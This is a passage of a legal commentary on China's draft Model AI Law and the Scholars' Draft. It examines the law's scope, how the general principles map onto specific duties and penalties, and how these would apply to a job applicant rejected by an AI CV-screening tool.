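Under the Scholars' Draft, a university laboratory that posts a model's weights online for free is outside the law. It has no risk assessment to carry out and no AI regulator to answer to, although the Civil Code still applies. Under 3.0, the law covers the laboratory, which has duties such as safety testing even if it qualifies for lighter liability. Lighter liability helps only after something has gone wrong, and only if the laboratory can prove that it met the conditions.

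The pure researchers and small providers that 2.0 exempts from filing would still be under the law, and research on the negative list would still need a permit. Zhou Hui also proposes special AI zones, where the host city would have more freedom to set its own rules. A zone could change what a company has to do in that city, but the company would still be under the law.

An exclusion doesn't always provide more relief than lighter liability. The EU AI Act exempts systems released under free and open-source licences, but Kazeeva finds the exemption very limited in practice. For general-purpose models, it removes only some disclosure duties and, for providers outside the Union, the duty to appoint a representative there. Article 41 of version 1.0 of the Model Law doesn't include an open-source exemption from appointing a representative.

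No published account of the later versions describes a new exclusion. Neither Zhou's summary of 2.0 nor the Zenodo description of *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.2.0* mentions one. For 3.0, the record by Zhou and colleagues lists open-source incentives and a safe harbour, both of which are relevant only where the law applies. The articles that Kazeeva quotes offer tax relief, government purchasing and reduced liability. The scope clause of either version could still exclude research or the military, so a lawyer should check it before concluding that there is no new exclusion.

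The definition of AI in version 3.0 is clearer about general-purpose models than the one in 1.0. As Kazeeva quotes it, the definition includes systems that serve "specific or general objectives", which settles the earlier doubt about whether chatbots were covered.

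## Working out what each general principle requires

Any activity that the law covers must also follow the general principles in Articles 3 to 14 of version 1.0. Half of these articles concern the state and impose no duties on companies. The other half bind everyone who develops, provides or uses AI, and later chapters add a more specific duty for most of them, which usually covers fewer people or situations than the principle.

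DigiChina's English translation makes the principles look weaker than they are. It uses "should" for 应当, the standard word for an obligation in Chinese statutes, so "should be people-centered" is a requirement rather than advice. The English translation of Zhang and Yang's Scholars' Draft uses "shall" for the same word.

### Principles for the state

Article 3 directs the state to coordinate development and security, and to regulate in an "inclusive and prudent" way, which roughly means letting a new industry develop while monitoring its risks. Under Articles 9 to 11, the state encourages energy saving, supports shared computing power and data, and helps write international rules. Article 12 names the responsible authorities. Article 13 divides governance among government, companies, industry bodies, the public and users, with users responsible for "self-discipline".

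A company can't really breach any of these principles. Article 9 is titled "green principle", but nothing in Chapter 4 limits how much electricity a developer uses to train a model. The principles affect companies mainly through how the state acts on them. Chapter 2 turns Article 10 into programmes for computing power, data and university courses. Article 69 applies the lenient side of Article 3 by letting a company avoid an administrative penalty if its compliance programme passes an evaluation.

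Article 70 gives these principles their own sanction. If a state body fails in its duties under the law, its superiors must order it to correct the failure, and the officials responsible face discipline. Officials seem unlikely to lose their posts, however, for doing too little to encourage energy saving.

### Principles for developers, providers and users

The table matches each of the other principles with the closest duty or liability rule.

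| Principle | Closest rule | Who that rule binds |
|---|---|---|
| Article 4: people-centred AI under human control | Article 50: humans can intervene or take over | Providers on the negative list |
| Article 5: safety/security | Articles 33 and 34: testing, repair, incident reports | Developers and providers |
| Article 6: openness and transparency | Article 35: information and labels | Providers, with developers' help |
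| Article 6: explainability | Article 36: explanations on request | Providers, with developers' help |
| Article 7: accountability | Article 66: compensation | Developers and providers |
| Article 8: fairness | Article 37: preventing bias | Developers and providers |
| Article 14: lawfulness | Articles 46 and 47: audits and internal rules | Providers |

All the principles in the table apply to users, but none of the matching rules does.

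### Human control

Article 4 requires that humans can always supervise and control AI. Article 50 requires a provider to ensure that humans can intervene or take over at any time while a product runs autonomously, but only if the product is on the negative list. If a company sells an AI agent that books travel and the regulator leaves such agents off the list, the company is still subject to Article 4 but has no specific duty to build a way to stop the agent halfway through a purchase.

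Developers on the list have no takeover duty either, because Article 42, which sets out their extra obligations, doesn't mention one. Article 25 does require them to have specialist staff for human supervision before they can get a permit. Even listed providers only have to make it possible for a person to intervene, whether or not anyone ever does.

Article 4 also makes human welfare the ultimate goal of AI. The duty closest to this goal is the ethics review in Article 40, which binds all developers and providers but leaves its content to other national rules.

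The Scholars' Draft applies human oversight more widely. Its Article 9 requires all developers and providers, but not users, to set up human supervision and audit mechanisms "in accordance with law", so the duty depends on rules set out elsewhere.

### Safety and security

Article 5 requires "necessary measures" to protect both the AI and its network data. The word it uses, 安全, covers accidents as well as attacks. Articles 33 and 34 provide the detail, requiring developers and providers to test AI before release, keep it stable throughout its life, keep records for tracing the causes of accidents, and repair vulnerabilities.

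Article 34 sets out what happens after an incident:

1. The developer acts immediately and tells the provider.
2. The provider takes its own measures, informs users and reports to the regulator. It may leave users uninformed if its measures effectively prevent real harm to them, but the regulator can overrule that choice.
3. The provider also notifies the developer, who must check whether the problem arose during development.
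4. If it did, the developer warns all other providers and suspends or withdraws the product until the problem is solved.

Version 1.0 turns this principle into duties more completely than any other principle, but it leaves a gap in users' duties. For example, Article 5 applies to a hospital that runs a diagnostic tool on an unprotected network, yet Article 33 only requires the developer and provider to guide the hospital towards safe use.

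Some Chinese scholars give 安全 an even wider meaning. In the symposium by Yang and colleagues, Yang Jianjun cites a 2023 white paper on AI safety standards that counts transparency, explainability, fairness and privacy as parts of 安全. If a regulator read Article 5 that way, it would also cover Article 6 and much of Article 8. Version 1.0 gives those principles separate articles, so its drafters probably meant something narrower by 安全.

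### Transparency and explanation

The English translation of Article 6 gets the main point wrong. The Chinese text requires people who develop, provide or use AI to take necessary measures to explain the purpose, workings and effects of the AI they develop and use. In the English, they must instead ensure that its "purpose, principles, and effects" adhere to openness, transparency and explainability, which reads like a circular statement of values rather than a duty to explain. The translators' "principles" is 原理, which here means how something works.

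Article 35 gives most of this duty to providers. Before anyone uses a product, the provider must inform users of its purpose, basic principles and main operating mechanism, its permit or filing details, and their rights and remedies. The provider must also tell people when they are interacting with AI, unless that is obvious, and label synthetic content. The information for users must be understandable to minors, elderly people and disabled people. This is the only requirement in Chapter 4 that follows up the second paragraph of Article 8, on the needs of those groups.

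Article 35 doesn't mention the AI's effects, although Article 6 does. A lender's software supplier could therefore describe how its credit model works without disclosing how many reliable borrowers the model rejects. The Scholars' Draft comes closer to covering effects, because its Article 33 requires providers to disclose a product's limitations, potential risks and possible impact on users' rights.

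The right to an explanation in Article 36 applies when a product has a large impact on individuals' rights and interests. A user can ask how the product makes decisions, and can complain if the explanation is unreasonable. Two features weaken the right. The provider may take account of the industry's level of technology, so it could argue that nobody can yet explain a large neural network properly. The article also refers to the process and method of decisions, so the provider may only have to give a general account of the product rather than the reasons for a particular result.

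In *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开*, Wang Yi (2026), an editor at the CASS Institute of Law, asks for explanations that users can act on, which Article 36 barely provides. For high-risk uses such as medical diagnosis and credit, Wang would require the explanation to cover the basis of the decision, the data sources and the factors that influenced it. When public authorities use AI to make decisions, people could use the explanation to seek a review, a correction or an exemption from the decision. Wang doesn't expect users to learn the technical details.

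### Fairness, accountability and lawfulness

Article 8 forbids only "unreasonable differential treatment" of individuals and organisations, so an employer may still prefer candidates with a licence that the job requires. Article 37 only requires developers and providers to take measures against harmful bias. A company that took every reasonable measure could argue that it had complied with Article 37 even if its product still discriminated. Article 8 prohibits the treatment itself, so it is stricter than Article 37 as well as wider.

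Article 7 makes developers, providers and users each responsible for their own activities. Article 66 puts this into practice only for developers and providers, so someone harmed by a user has to rely on other law. If developers' or providers' AI infringes a person's rights and causes damage, and they have failed in their obligations under the law, they must pay compensation unless they can prove that they were not at fault. Putting the burden of proof on the defendant helps claimants, who can rarely see inside a model. A court can base the amount of compensation on the claimant's loss or the defendant's gain.

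Wang Yi, citing a 2025 article by Zhou Hui, suggests varying the liability standard by stage. The law would presume fault during design and development, mix fault-based and strict liability during training and deployment, and rely mainly on strict liability once the system serves the public. Strict liability means a company pays even if it was careful. Article 66 has one standard for every stage, so the proposal would be a considerable change for anyone running a service open to the public.

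Article 14 is the most specific of the principles. It requires respect for "socialist core values", the Communist Party's official list of twelve values, including patriotism, harmony and the rule of law. It bans generating content such as incitement to subversion or separatism, pornography and harmful falsehoods. Other parts protect intellectual property, competition, consumers, workers, health, reputation and privacy.

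Much of this repeats existing law, since Article 14 describes the banned content as prohibited by laws and regulations. Chapter 4 has no article on harmful content. The closest duties are for providers to audit their legal compliance at least every two years and to have internal rules for data security, risk control and quality.

### Whether anyone can enforce the principles

Article 61, the general penalty clause, sets two levels of penalty. The regulator can order corrections, confiscate illegal gains and suspend a service, and can fine a company up to one million yuan if it refuses to correct a breach. In serious cases, the maximum fine rises to 50 million yuan or 4% of the previous year's revenue. Managers and staff who are directly responsible also face personal fines.

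The clause covers breaches of Articles 34 to 51 in developing or providing AI. Read literally, it excludes all the general principles, everything users do, and the safety duty in Article 33.

The omission of Article 33 is almost certainly another numbering mistake in version 1.0, since moving the range back by one article makes it match the duties chapter exactly. It would also be strange to fine a company for reporting an accident badly but not for failing to test before release, which Article 33 requires, even if some of the article's other duties, such as publishing best practices, are arguably too loose to punish.

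If the draft became law unchanged, the mistake would still matter, because a regulator could hardly impose a heavy fine based on what the drafters had probably meant. But the regulator would often have another ground for a fine. A company that released an untested product might also have breached Article 38, which requires providers to identify and evaluate risks before use, or Article 39, on safety evaluations, and both articles are within the range.

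The drafters probably meant to exclude the principles, which remain outside the range even after the correction. This is sensible, because nobody could predict how far a product could fall short of being "people-centred" before it justified a fine of 4% of revenue.

Other provisions could still give the principles some force. Article 66 refers to obligations under "this Law" without limiting them to particular articles, so a claimant could argue that a provider who broke the ban in Article 8 had breached such an obligation. Article 67 lets prosecutors and certain organisations sue when someone provides AI in violation of the law and infringes many people's rights. These arguments work best for articles with definite wording, such as Articles 8 and 14, and they work only against developers and providers.

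A principle without penalties can also serve as a basis for later rules. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* describes a recent example, the new Article 20 of China's Cybersecurity Law. Article 20 requires the state to support AI innovation and strengthen ethical governance and safety supervision. It sets no detailed compliance duties, but it gives regulators a statutory basis for adding them.

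Neither Zhou Hui's account of version 2.0 nor the record of version 3.0 by Zhou and colleagues mentions a correction. The faulty range may no longer be in version 3.0, though. That version has an Article 83, and version 1.0 has no article numbered that high, so the drafters must have renumbered much of the text.

### What the principles do for the rejected applicant

In the CV-screening example, the employer that rejected the applicant for her low ranking is a user, so it has to follow Articles 4, 8 and 14. If a recruiter reads her CV before rejecting her, the employer can say that a human remained in control. That defence is much weaker if the employer automatically rejects everyone below a certain score. If the model lowers her score for a career break irrelevant to the job, the rejection is arguably unreasonable differential treatment. The regulator couldn't fine the employer in any of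 these cases.

The platform has to manage the model's inputs and outputs to prevent bias. It must inform the employer about the product, but it may not have to tell the applicant that AI scored her. The relevant part of Article 35 protects people who interact with AI, and sending in a CV might not count as interacting.

Only the employer, as the user, can demand an explanation under Article 36. Since the test is the impact on "individuals", the effect on the applicant should be enough to justify the request. The employer could then pass the explanation on to her, but version 1.0 does not require the employer to request one.

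Suppose the model misreads two-column CVs and gives them all low scores. Under Article 34, the platform must repair the fault and notify the developer, who must warn other platforms if the fault arose in development. But the Singapore firm that trained the model counts as a provider, not a developer, so the article, read literally, requires nobody to warn the other platforms.

Her best option is to claim compensation under Article 66 from the platform and the Singapore firm, which would have to disprove fault. If the tool had harmed thousands of applicants, prosecutors could sue under Article 67.

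Article 35 of the Scholars' Draft would suit the job applicant better. Anyone whose rights an AI product may significantly affect, even if they don't use it, could ask the provider for an explanation, reject a decision made solely by AI and request a new one with human participation. But the employer could still answer that a recruiter had made the final decision, and her request would go to the platform, which has no power to hire her.

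### "Human autonomy" in version 2.0

Zhou Hui's 2024 account of version 2.0, in the symposium, lists a governance principle followed by human autonomy (人类自主), safety, transparency and explainability, and fairness, "etc." The list doesn't mention accountability, but because it ends with "etc.", this doesn't show that version 2.0 lacks an accountability principle.

Zhou doesn't define human autonomy, which may be a new name for Article 4 or a separate principle. Article 4 in 1.0 is headed "people-centred" (以人为本), and control is only one part of it. The word for autonomy, 自主, is the one Article 71 uses for the independence of AI systems. Applied to humans, it could simply mean that people stay in charge, or it could mean that they make their own choices free of manipulation. The second reading would affect products such as recommendation feeds.

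The later versions also add measures that could support the principles. Zhou writes that under 2.0 the AI regulator would set up a committee of ethics experts, and that tax credits would encourage developers and providers to spend more on safety. For 3.0, the record by Zhou and colleagues refers to ethical review throughout the AI life cycle.

### Whether the principles set priorities

Suppose a hospital wants to start using an AI triage tool now, but the regulator wants to wait because another six months of testing would make it safer. Article 3 supports both positions, and nothing in Articles 3 to 14 determines which should prevail.

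The Scholars' Draft puts its ethics principle first, in an article on personal freedom, dignity and the public interest. Zhang Linghan says in the symposium that this order stresses the role of ethics in steering the industry, and that innovation should never come at the expense of individual rights. The order has limited legal effect because the draft has no rule for conflicts between principles. The next article encourages innovation, and Zhang also repeats the view that failing to develop is the greatest insecurity.

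Wang Yi thinks this kind of balancing can't succeed. Wang argues that most Chinese proposals assign weights to efficiency, safety and innovation, and that they fail to win agreement because the technology changes quickly and companies, users and government want different things. Wang cites Zhou Hui's 2025 article as an example of this approach.

Wang would instead make trust the purpose of the law and organise it around four principles:

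- building trust in AI
- sorting AI into high, medium and low risk
- adapting the rules to each setting
- dividing the work between government, companies and society

Wang sees trust as the condition for the other three values, so it would not compete with them. People who trust a system use it more and share data, and companies that trust the regulator invest more in new products. Regulators would measure trust through surveys, independent tests and complaints, and relax or tighten supervision accordingly.

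This improves on a bare list of values because it gives the regulator something to measure, but it doesn't remove the conflict. Wang's idea of trust includes both the public's trust in the technology and companies' trust in stable rules. A sudden ban after an accident might restore public trust but destroy companies' trust. Surveys can also mislead, since people may trust a pleasant chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice. The hospital would still need to know how much testing is enough.

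In 2024, Zhou Hui said he expected development and safety to support each other. He described the principles as the starting point for chapters that turn them into steps companies can carry out and regulators can check. Where the experts couldn't yet reach a conclusion, he thought the law should set a direction and leave room for later rules.

His answer is convincing for safety, because version 1.0 sets out what a company must do before release and after an accident. It is much less convincing for human control, because the takeover duty depends on a negative list that the regulator has not yet written. That list would determine whether the hospital must keep a nurse who can overrule the triage tool.
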